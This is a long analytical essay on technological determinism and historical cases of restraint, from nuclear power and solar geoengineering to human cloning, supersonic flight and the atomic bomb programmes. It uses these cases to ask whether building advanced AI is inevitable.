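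Airliners began to use inertial guidance around 1970, as missiles already did. A system that drifted by about one nautical mile per hour of flight could get a plane across an ocean, so airlines saw little reason to pay for anything better. Manufacturers competed on cost and reliability instead, and accuracy largely levelled off. The same physics applied to missiles and airliners, so improvements in accuracy must have depended on what customers wanted.

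MacKenzie's missile case goes further than the bicycle case. Long-range missiles would very likely have existed because both superpowers wanted them, but missiles accurate enough to hit a silo might have come much later or not at all. People can decline to pursue a level of performance even when they already have the basic technology. This matters for advanced AI because it is defined by its level of performance.

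However, airlines could stop at "good enough" partly because no airline would have lost its business to a rival that navigated more precisely. The US Air Force, by contrast, faced a rival that was also making its missiles more accurate. The Soviet navy even used star sightings to correct the course of submarine missiles before the American navy did. MacKenzie's evidence shows that organisations produced the trend towards greater accuracy, but not that either superpower could easily have stopped pursuing it.

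### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast that it would double every two years instead, and the industry kept roughly to that pace for about four decades. Doubling every two years for 40 years multiplies the number by 2²⁰, or about a million.

Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing, argued in *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005) that progress in computer chips was an example of technological determinism, despite his colleagues' objections to the idea. He noted that chips had improved at a steady rate through great changes in politics and the economy, and that people had adapted their lives to the result. MacKenzie explained the same steady improvement as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chip companies believed the forecast that it would continue,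 so each planned to have the next generation ready on time, expecting its rivals to do the same. From the 1990s the industry also published roadmaps listing the technical problems companies had to solve and the deadlines for solving them.

MacKenzie is right that the trend didn't run by itself. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to achieve the doubling as in the early 1970s. Companies had to keep deciding to spend more. But an industry can't make every forecast come true by believing it. Around 2000, Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz and had a strong incentive to get there. Processors stalled at around 4 gigahertz because of the heat they produced.

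Ceruzzi and MacKenzie are probably both partly right. Physics allowed transistors to become much smaller, but it allowed far less improvement in clock speeds. How quickly the industry shrank transistors depended on how it organised and paid for the work. If each doubling had taken two and a half years instead of two, the millionfold increase would have needed 50 years instead of 40, and a chip that arrived in 2015 would have arrived in 2025. A slightly slower pace, hardly noticeable in any one year, might have delayed the AI models that depend on such chips by about a decade.

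### What constructivists leave out

The political theorist Langdon Winner, whose book *Autonomous Technology* (1977) had helped provoke the constructivists, answered them in a 1993 paper, *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*. He complained that they explain in detail how people came to build a machine but lose interest in what the machine does to people. He also argued that because they study the groups that took part in a dispute, they overlook those who never had a say. A history of an automated factory might cover its engineers, managers and customers but leave out the workers, whom nobody consulted.

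Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, examine how power affects design. On the usual constructivist account, designers stop changing a machine once every relevant group accepts that it works for them. But some groups have far more money and influence than others, and those with little may put up with a design because they can't change it.

As Hess notes, Winner accepted that determinist scholarship had methodological faults, but warned against throwing out the baby with the "methodological bath water". He wasn't defending hard determinism, since he thought people could steer technology, but that they mostly "sleepwalk" through the changes it makes to their lives until a danger becomes obvious.

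Winner later granted that constructivist methods are useful for reconstructing past choices, but called them "distinctly impotent" for present ones. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes the passage in his essay *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). Winner's criticism is harsh but largely fair, because Pinch and Bijker could identify the groups that mattered to the bicycle only by knowing how the dispute had ended, and nobody has that advantage with AI. Zachary thinks little has changed in the 25 years since Winner's remark. Politicians and engineers still tend to describe AI as a force that acts on society from outside, and that people can at best surround with guardrails.

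Dotson (2015) worries that citizens who think a technology is unavoidable will adapt to it and won't try to steer it. Hess agrees that beliefs matter, but he doesn't think they are enough to explain the outcome. Large companies and wealthy donors, for example, helped spread the idea that firms should be free to innovate without asking permission. Their opponents need organisation and powerful allies as well as better arguments. If Hess is right, convincing the public that advanced AI is avoidable would not by itself do much to stop it.

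### Free choices that add up to a fixed result

Dafoe noticed that researchers in this field who look closely at individual decisions tend to become constructivists, while those who compare whole centuries or civilisations tend to become determinists. He suggests that both can be right, because people may have much freedom at the small scale even though the large-scale result hardly depends on what any of them chooses.

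In the interview he illustrates this with an imaginary science of waves. Some researchers study how wind ripples the water, and others study what happens when they throw rocks into it. Another researcher reports that the water everywhere is highest when the moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can yet explain how the moon moves water. Still, Dafoe accepts that determinists need a mechanism, and he proposes military and economic competition. Critics of determinism had long said that a new technology only opens a door, and he replies that competition "forces us through".

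A society can safely ignore a new technology as long as its rivals ignore it too. Once one society adopts the technology and becomes richer or stronger, the others must copy it or risk losing land, trade or independence. Eventually, nearly all the surviving societies use it, including those whose members disliked it. Farming may have spread this way. Evidence suggests it made many people less healthy than foraging had, but it could feed far more people on the same land.

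The speed of this process depends on the size of the advantage. As an illustration, suppose that the societies using a technology start with 1% of the world's resources, and that each year their resources grow by a proportion *s* relative to everyone else's. After *t* years, the ratio of their resources to everyone else's is

(1/99) × (1 + *s*)ᵗ

They hold half the world's resources when this ratio reaches 1. That takes about 920 years if *s* is 0.5%, 230 years if it is 2%, and 25 years if it is 20%. Rivals can shorten this time by copying, but a modest advantage gives them little reason to hurry. Such competition can support the near-term version of the inevitability claim only if the advantage is very large.

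Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, brought gun-making under central control and paid gunsmiths not to make guns. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology, because some gunsmiths kept working and villagers used guns to protect their crops from animals. But development largely stopped, and Japan fell far behind Europe. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demanded that Japan open to trade, and promised to come back with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government took power and began learning everything it could from the West.

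This is good evidence that a society can't stay behind its rivals forever, but it is also evidence that one can do so for more than two centuries. A pause in AI development a tenth as long would make the near-term version of the inevitability claim false.

Dafoe also gives a peaceful example, from the historian Thomas Hughes. Britain's many small electricity systems suited a preference for local control, but they cost too much to last. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, although in 1926 Parliament had already created the board that built the national grid. No military threat forced Britain to change its electricity system, so economic pressure can push a country towards a technology without one.

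### When competition leaves room for choice

Dafoe's mechanism depends on strong competition, a large advantage for those who adopt the technology, and the absence of an agreement among competitors to forgo it.

Japan could hold out partly because it was an island. Many countries today are even better protected, by powerful allies or their own nuclear weapons. Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a great deal, but adds that the fear of falling behind a rival still strongly affects domestic politics. Economic competition is harsher, at least for companies, which can go bankrupt within a few years if they refuse a profitable technology, while countries rarely disappear. But governments write the rules that companies compete under, and can change them if they dislike the result, at least within their own borders.

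Advanced AI could give a country a larger advantage than almost any earlier technology, because it could speed up both economic growth and weapons research. A country that lost control of it would gain no advantage. The advantage might also be smaller than people expect if rivals could copy the AI within months, or if factories and laboratories could not keep up with the ideas it produced.

If no competitor adopts a technology, no one falls behind by going without it. Dafoe's theory therefore supports the single-actor version of the inevitability claim much better than the agreement version. But it helps explain why agreements are fragile. The larger the advantage a technology gives, the more a country can gain by cheating, so an agreement on advanced AI would need a way for the other countries to detect cheating in time to respond.

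Leaders of governments and companies also react to competition that hasn't happened yet. They try to work out what their rivals will do and adopt a technology before anyone forces them to. Dafoe compares this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel, where engineers can discover a bad design without crashing an aeroplane. Reacting in advance makes the theory hard to test because, as Dafoe admits, a critic can always say that leaders were following an ideology of capitalism or military greatness and were not under real pressure.

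They can also misjudge the danger. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that soldiers and political leaders often see technology as transformative. The United States began its atomic bomb project for fear of a German bomb, but Zachary notes that Germany never made a sustained effort to build one. When such a fear drives a race, reliable information about what rivals are doing may be enough to slow it.

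Selection is also most reliable when there are many competitors and plenty of time. Thousands of societies faced a choice about farming, so any one leader's decisions made little difference to how far it spread. Only a few companies, in two countries, are close to building advanced AI, so particular people may matter a great deal. Dafoe seems to agree. He was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind when he gave the interview, and he explained that he had joined because, at pivotal moments in history, much depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. That view is hard to reconcile with strong determinism about AI, though he could reply that those people will influence how someone builds it, not whether anyone does.

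## Have valuable civilian technologies been held back, and for how long?

Under Dafoe's theory, a society can do without a technology if its rivals do the same or if the technology gives them little advantage. Japan's guns are the classic case, and Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has been collecting others. In a forum comment, he counted about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and warned that many needed much more investigation. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has studied a few cases in more detail.

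### Unbuilt technologies leave few traces

Maas describes some of his cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). For centuries nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills, apparently because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee rejected OGAS, a plan for a national computer network. France dropped its hovertrains, which floated on a cushion of air. Risk and cost ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft.

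Maas argues that people underestimate how often technologies are held back because they remember the dangerous weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed to stop them. Projects cancelled at the planning stage get little attention, and some left no public record. A historian who does find one may assume that the engineers knew it would never work and would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas grants that this is sometimes true, but in other cases he finds that the cause was political infighting, treaty commitments or real worry about the risks.

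He is right about the missing records, but they can also mislead in the other direction. If nobody built a machine, nobody tested its promoters' claims. A long list of cancelled projects will include some that would never have worked and some that ended for several reasons at once. One of Maas's examples, Project West Ford, was an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit and bounce radio signals off them. The Air Force put needles into orbit in 1963, and they worked for a while. Astronomers protested, but communications satellites were also already doing the same job better.

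Some of the delays on Maas's list aren't restraint. For example, nobody decided against the flying shuttle. Like Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiples, the list also has no total to compare it with. It does show that restraint sometimes happens, but it is too weak to support Maas's view that the record of restraint is better than rational self-interest would predict.

It can also be hard to say whether people have abandoned a technology. *Pulling the plug on a technology*, an article from Maastricht University, describes Zahar Koretsky's research on cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground stations release particles to make clouds drop rain. By 1974 the United States was spending about $100 million a year on it, adjusted for inflation. Then the public learned that the military had used it in the Vietnam War. By 2000 federal spending had fallen to barely $1 million a year, but small-scale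 seeding against drought continued. Researchers have paid less attention to such declines than to the rise of new technologies, a habit that the essay collection *Technologies in Decline* calls "innovation bias".

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* uses a narrower definition than Maas. A case counts only if someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to other people, which excludes projects that were merely too expensive. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists over a dozen further candidates, from airships to fracking, but the group has investigated only three: solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

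In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, which is faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa says he thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. But nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. Korzekwa thinks this is because the people who approve trials get blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives early.

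He also points out a weakness in all three cases. It is often unclear whether any one company or person could have collected the benefit. Pfizer might have sold about as many doses if its vaccine had arrived two months earlier, so it had little reason to fight the rules. A technology can be worth a trillion dollars to the world but very little to anyone who could build it. When that happens, the fact that nobody built it is not good evidence that anyone resisted a temptation to do so.

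### Solar geoengineering

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 15 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the world cooled by roughly half a degree Celsius for about a year.

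*Resisted Technological Temptation* (Jeffrey Heninger, AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that a full programme would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The benefits would be spread over the whole world, so any one actor has much less incentive to pay for it. The report estimates that a large country acting alone would gain on the order of $10 billion a year, which for the United States is about 0.03% of national income. A coastal city could protect itself for the same money or less by building levees. An oil company might gain a little, but the backlash could outweigh the gain.

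The technology is also less certain to do what people want. Particles in the stratosphere could begin to cool the planet within months (Lazard 2026, *Planetary Power*), but they would also change rainfall, and for some regions climate models disagree about whether it would increase or decrease. Dakota Gruener runs Reflective, an organisation that promotes research on the subject. Gruener (2026) writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* that after six decades of work, nobody knows whether the world could ever use the technique responsibly. Heninger is therefore more confident than the evidence allows that its risks are much smaller than those of continued warming. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, also questions the benefits, arguing that climate change has so far done too little harm to justify even research on the technique.

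Scientists did much to hold back solar geoengineering. Until 2006 they had an informal taboo against writing about it, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then Paul Crutzen, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on the ozone layer, published an article proposing serious research. By 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year.

Outdoor experiments met a different obstacle. In 2015, Harvard researchers began planning SCoPEx, in which they would release chalk dust from a balloon to see how it spread and reflected light. Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* recounts how Indigenous groups and environmental organisations opposed even a test flight over Sweden, and how Harvard gave up the project in 2024. That year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a test of a related idea, spraying salt water to brighten clouds.

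Opponents were worried about what the research would lead to, not about the direct effects of the tests. Such an experiment might release about a kilogram of particles, far less than an ordinary plane flight emits, according to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*. The opponents' success also strengthened the case against deployment, because governments won't use an untested technique, and the lack of tests is a reason to think it unsafe.

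Most of this restraint came from scientists, funding agencies and local councils who separately declined to help. It did not come from one country's decision or an agreement among countries. Lazard notes that the UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. Hundreds of researchers did sign a call for governments to stop funding the work.

It has weakened since. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a three-day meeting on climate intervention that over 250 people attended in Reykjavik in October 2026. The British government's research agency, ARIA, has committed £57 million, some of it for small outdoor experiments. But in April 2026 ARIA had not confirmed any British sites, and each experiment must first go through local consultation, a published environmental assessment and review by an independent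 committee. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* describes one project that will send up mineral dust in a box carried by a balloon and bring all of it back down.

Private companies have fewer such hurdles. Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It hopes to sell its services to governments. The company has no current plans for outdoor tests, according to SRM360's *Stardust*. Some supporters of geoengineering dislike private development. Climate policy researcher Cynthia Scharf told the German broadcaster DW that she worries private money could outgrow government funding without being accountable to anyone.

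Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, didn't wait for permission. Since 2022 it has launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits" to pay for them. It is a good example of Kevin Kelly's "mad tinkerer", who builds a thing once, regardless of what everyone else thinks. But by 2025 its balloons had released only about 0.1 tonnes of the gas, one 150-millionth of what Pinatubo released. Mexico announced that it would ban such launches, and Tennessee and Florida have passed bans, as Poulin reports. According to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026), the company has 13 months of cash left. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) thinks that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate.

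The lost decades of research will also go on causing delay. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* divides the remaining work into stages:

| Stage before deliberate cooling | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review of existing knowledge | 2–3 years | $30–75 million |
| Small outdoor experiments | 4–8 years | $70–150 million |
| Tests of how particles spread worldwide | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion |

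If done one after another, the stages would take 10 to 22 years and cost between $370 million and about $1.4 billion. Money is not the obstacle. Even if governments approved everything tomorrow, deliberate cooling under this plan would start no earlier than about 2036, more than 60 years after the 1974 proposal that AI Impacts treats as the start of the case.

### Nuclear power

In the 1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission planned for a thousand nuclear plants by 2000, according to the newsletter essay *The axis of US decline*. The country had about a hundred reactors that year, even though nuclear power was known to work.

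Opposition to nuclear power began locally. In the early 1960s protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Protests elsewhere grew into national organisations, which never got nuclear power banned but pressed for stricter regulation. In his companion study of nuclear power, also called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Heninger reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially harmful because builders had to redo finished work. Between 1978 and 2013, companies didn't start any reactor that they later finished.

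Along with regulation, slower growth in electricity demand after the 1973 oil crisis and rising interest rates held back nuclear power. Utilities cancelled coal plants as well. But South Korea has built reactors for about a quarter of what they cost in the United States, so the American price isn't physically necessary. Korzekwa adds that the slowdown itself kept prices high, because builders had few new plants to learn from. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity had cut the cost by a roughly constant fraction as builders gained experience.

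Heninger estimates what the United States gave up by supposing that a fifth of its electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from cheap nuclear plants instead of coal. At a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour, the country would spend $16 billion less each year and avoid about $30 billion of climate damage. He estimates that the switch would also save up to 20,000 lives a year, assuming coal causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour. That death rate is too high for American coal today, because plants have closed or installed better filters. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* in 2023 that pollution from American coal plants killed about 1,600 older people in 2020, or roughly two per terawatt-hour. Heninger's rate is much closer for earlier decades, when the plants were dirtier.

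Barnett and colleagues discount this case because a country without nuclear power could still burn coal or gas. Heninger's own estimates partly support them. He finds that nuclear power would have saved almost nothing in direct costs compared with natural gas, even under better regulation, so a utility that chose gas was making a reasonable business decision. The substitutes were much worse for people's lungs and for the climate, but the utility didn't pay for those harms. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that substitutes made restraint easier, but they haven't shown that restraint would have failed without substitutes.

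Countries restrained nuclear power to very different degrees. After the oil crisis, France's government committed to nuclear power without a public or parliamentary debate, and France came to get about 70% of its electricity from it. In Italy, the anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and by 1990 the country had closed all four of its plants. A later government called this a mistake that had cost over €50 billion, but it wanted to build reactors and so had a reason to choose a high figure. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected that government's plans.

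Fukushima also led Germany to give up nuclear power, which supplied about 22% of its electricity in 2010. Angela Merkel's government responded to mass protests by ordering every plant to close, knowing that this would be expensive, and the last three shut in April 2023. One analysis that Heninger cites estimated that closing the first half of the plants added $3.4 billion a year in running costs and carbon emissions and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. It valued the reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk at about $0.2 billion.

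These were all national decisions, made without any international agreement to stop. Other countries carried on, so the world's reactors generated more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year. National restraint still worked for decades, because any disadvantage Germany faced relative to France was too small to make it reverse its decision.

Several of these decisions are now being reversed. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government drafted a law to permit reactors again. In June 2025 the World Bank ended its ban on funding nuclear projects, according to Slashdot's *World Bank lifts ban on funding nuclear energy in boost to industry*. But Taiwan closed its last working reactor in May 2025.

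In the United States, much of the new demand comes from AI companies. Safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf write that these companies are seeking between five and 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and takes most of a decade to build, so new construction can't meet that date, and companies are turning to old plants instead. C3 News Magazine describes a plan to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that partly melted down in 1979, and sell all of its electricity to Microsoft. Nuclear power now has buyers who would gain a lot from it and can afford it. How fast American restraint on nuclear power gives way will be a good test of whether that restraint ever depended on more than cheap gas.

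### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Governments began to ban human cloning almost at once, long before anybody could do it. France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty in 2001, but countries could not agree on whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Many countries have their own bans. The United States has no federal law specifically prohibiting human cloning, although several states do and the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over it.

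Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep was born, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning pays off too slowly to test whether valuable technologies can be held back, because only one human generation has passed since it became feasible. They are right that the payoff is slow. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait 25 years for the clones to grow up, and the clones might not choose to work in science.

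They probably overstate how feasible human cloning was. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When researchers in Shanghai cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants. With similar results in humans, dozens of women would have to go through failed pregnancies for each living child. Doctors had an obvious reason not to try, and hardly any patients were asking them to. Cloning is therefore useful but unsurprising evidence that people can hold back a technology for a generation when very few of them want it.

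Heritable gene editing is a harder test, because more people might want it. Doctors would alter an embryo's DNA, and the child would pass the change on to later generations. Parents could use it to prevent serious inherited diseases and perhaps, one day, to choose traits such as height. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none explicitly allowed it. Since the end of 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications for it.

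In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos, despite the prohibition, to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited DNA was born later. He had kept the work secret from most of his colleagues, and no inspector had noticed, since an editing laboratory looks much like any other fertility laboratory. If restraint succeeds only when nobody ever breaks the prohibition, it failed within a few years of the tools becoming available.

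The aftermath was more encouraging for those who favour restraint. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China made such work a specific crime. By the end of 2025 nobody had credibly reported a fourth gene-edited child. A competitor who copied him would have faced notoriety and a criminal record, and the child would have benefited little, because there were already safe ways to prevent infection from an HIV-positive father.

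Embryo editing also has a substitute. Most couples who carry an inherited disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so only a few need editing. Barnett and colleagues' argument about substitutes is stronger than their argument about slow payoff. Parents don't have children to win a competition between nations, and a couple who wanted a healthy baby would get the benefit within a year.

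The restraint is now under pressure. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to research the editing of human embryos. That May, professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, which suggests they doubted that existing norms would hold. Britain ended its ban on mitochondrial donation in a more orderly way. It legalised the technique, which replaces a small part of the DNA a child inherits, in 2015, and doctors there had reported eight births by July 2025.

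### Supersonic passenger flight

Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. No airline has offered supersonic flights since, so the crossing now takes about twice as long. Concorde is the only one of the five cases in which people can no longer buy something they once could.

Stalled technologies of this kind have two usual explanations. Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* associates one with the investor Peter Thiel, who thinks societies have chosen safety and regulation over bold inventions. The other comes from the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who sees slow progress as the historical norm and puts more weight on physical limits.

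Thiel's side can point to the noise rules. An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground beneath it, which people hear as a boom. In 1964 the American government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, producing 1,253 booms, to see whether people would get used to them. At the end, about a quarter of residents said they could never live with the booms. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so even a quiet supersonic aircraft would have been banned. Other countries had similar rules.

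But supersonic flight was still allowed over the oceans, and even there it did not pay. Flying at twice the speed of sound takes a lot of energy, and Concorde burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. The British and French governments had paid to develop it, and only their national airlines bought it. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it in January 1973, before the American ban took effect and before the price of oil rose sharply that autumn. They may well have expected the ban, since the government had proposed it in 1970, but they also knew what the fuel would cost. The Soviet Union, where noise protests were not much of a constraint, withdrew its supersonic airliner in 1978 after about seven months of passenger flights.

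Smil's kind of explanation therefore fits this case better. The ban did hurt the industry somewhat, because a manufacturer whose planes could also have flown from New York to Los Angeles might have sold more of them and learned to make better ones. But airlines seem never to have had much temptation to fly supersonic, since they make more money with slower, fuller planes. AI Impacts would therefore have to leave supersonic flight off its list, at least for the routes over water.

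In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the 1973 ban and replace it with a noise standard. In January 2025 a test aircraft built by the American company Boom Supersonic had broken the sound barrier without a boom audible on the ground, according to the company. NASA first flew the X-59, an experimental aircraft shaped to turn the boom into a quiet thump, in October 2025. It is still unclear whether airlines can make money from such aircraft, and none was flying passengers at supersonic speed in late 2026.

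### Delays, not permanent stops

| Technology | What held it back | How long | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Scientists' norms and local opposition | 52 years since the 1974 proposal | Small experiments, no large-scale use |
| Nuclear power | National politics and regulation | 35 years between lasting construction starts in the US; 36 years without a plant in Italy | Reviving in several countries |
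| Human cloning | Early bans, medical risk and little demand | 29 years since Dolly | No credible report of a birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Bans and scientists' norms | Broken once, in 2018 | Three known births; start-ups preparing research |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Cost, and noise rules over land | 23 years without a service | Test aircraft flying; US ban under repeal |

Of these technologies, cloning comes closest to having been stopped altogether. Individual countries stopped nuclear power for decades, but others kept using it and selling the equipment, so a country that reversed its decision could buy a modern reactor. The remaining cases are delays of uncertain length. No one can be sure a delay is temporary until it ends, and several of these cases would have looked more settled in 2020 than they do now.

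Restraint took the least effort where it came early. Before 2006 almost nobody had a career in geoengineering, and one editor or funding committee could do a lot to keep it that way. Opponents of nuclear power faced an existing industry and needed years of protest and several accidents to make progress. Korzekwa suspects that accidents like Fukushima have a lasting influence partly because campaigners keep citing them, regardless of how many people died.

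Restraint was also easier to enforce when the technology was hard to hide. A company can't secretly build a nuclear power station, and everyone along a supersonic airliner's route can hear it. He Jiankui's laboratory was easy to hide, and he was caught only because he wanted people to know what he had done. Restraint in that case depended much more on other scientists' opinion of him than on inspection.

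None of the five technologies offered its first user a large, quick gain. The benefits of geoengineering and clean air would go mostly to other people, cloning would take a generation to produce benefits, most couples could test embryos instead of editing them, and supersonic flight was barely profitable. The cases therefore refute the claim that people soon build whatever is feasible and valuable to the world, but not Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim about technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, because none of the five clearly has such advantages.

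However, this is easier to say now than it would have been at the time. In the 1960s the officials who planned a thousand American reactors thought nuclear power would be the basis of a modern economy, and might well have said that no serious country could refuse it. Italy refused it and remained one of the world's ten largest economies.

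## What does the record of nuclear and biological weapons show?

None of the civilian technologies clearly gave its first user a large, quick gain, but a new weapon can. Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the "true test" of whether people can control technology, because no conventional weapon comes close to them. Dafoe's theory of competition supports this view, since a country that forgoes a decisive weapon may lose a war to one that doesn't. Restraint should therefore be least likely to hold for such weapons.

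### From fission to a decision

In December 1938 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons, and Hahn published the result almost at once. Someone could have found this earlier, since Enrico Fermi's team in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the atoms were breaking apart, but hardly anyone followed it up.

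A bomb also needs a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits causes others to split. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, names only two physicists who thought of one before the news of fission, Leo Szilard in 1933 and Lev Landau in 1934. After the news came out in January 1939, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility within about a week. Szilard tried to persuade the others to keep quiet. Fermi disagreed but accepted a majority vote against publishing. Szilard's attempt failed because one team, Joliot-Curie's in Paris, published anyway. By the end of April, German officials had started a secret project.

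The nuclear chain reaction is as good an example of multiple discovery as aluminium smelting, but building a bomb took far more than having the idea. All five major powers of the Second World War began research, and only the United States finished a bomb before the war ended. Ord calls this something of a natural experiment, because the five governments were working with the same physics.

Britain was the first country to take the atomic bomb seriously enough to decide to build one. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. Two physicists in Leningrad soon reached a similar result, as David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, explains in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). The two pairs weren't fully independent, since both built on a paper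 that Peierls had published. In July 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible within a few years, and Winston Churchill decided to go ahead.

The Americans were behind. In August 1939, Albert Einstein had signed a letter, drafted with Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which achieved little. When the British report arrived, the committee's chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied, and told the American physicist Ernest Lawrence what the report contained. Lawrence and others then persuaded the US government to back the work. The United States spent about $15 million on it in the first three years and about $1.8 billion in the next three.

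Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have built a bomb during the war without British help. The historian Alex Wellerstein also thinks an American bomb by the summer of 1945 was unlikely without the British push. They disagree about Einstein's letter. Ord gives Szilard the largest role in getting the American government involved, while Wellerstein doubts that the letter made much difference, because the committee it led to had concluded by early 1941 that a bomb was a distant prospect. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, called the British contribution helpful but not vital, but he also wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

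The physicists were therefore much easier to replace than the political commitment. Several people could, and did, work out each piece of the theory. But for more than two years the United States, the richest country in the world, had the theory, the scientists and a warning from Einstein, and did not try to build a bomb.

### The German programme

Germany had a head start, and its army set up a uranium project in 1939. The historian Mark Walker writes for the Deutsches Museum that the army's weapons office reviewed the project in late 1941, when the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled and the war economy was under strain. The office concluded that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed the project to a civilian agency. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, supported further research, but it stayed small. Holloway has seen an estimate that about 1,000 people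 worked on the project in all. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Race for the Bomb* notes that Germany never turned it into a large industrial programme.

After the war, the physicist Werner Heisenberg and some of his colleagues encouraged the belief that they had not wanted to build a bomb for Hitler. Mark Walker's book on the German bomb project treats this as a legend. In 1942 Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium could yield an explosive of unimaginable power, and argued for continuing the research because the Americans were probably doing the same. Reed's (2025) review of the book, *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists more mundane causes for the project's failure, including poor coordination, low priority and limited resources.

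The German decision counts against the idea that a government will pursue any weapon that promises an enormous advantage. The weapon also has to be ready soon enough to be useful, and it competes with other projects for steel, money and engineers. The decision was not restraint in the usual sense, because officials did not think they could have had the weapon in time.

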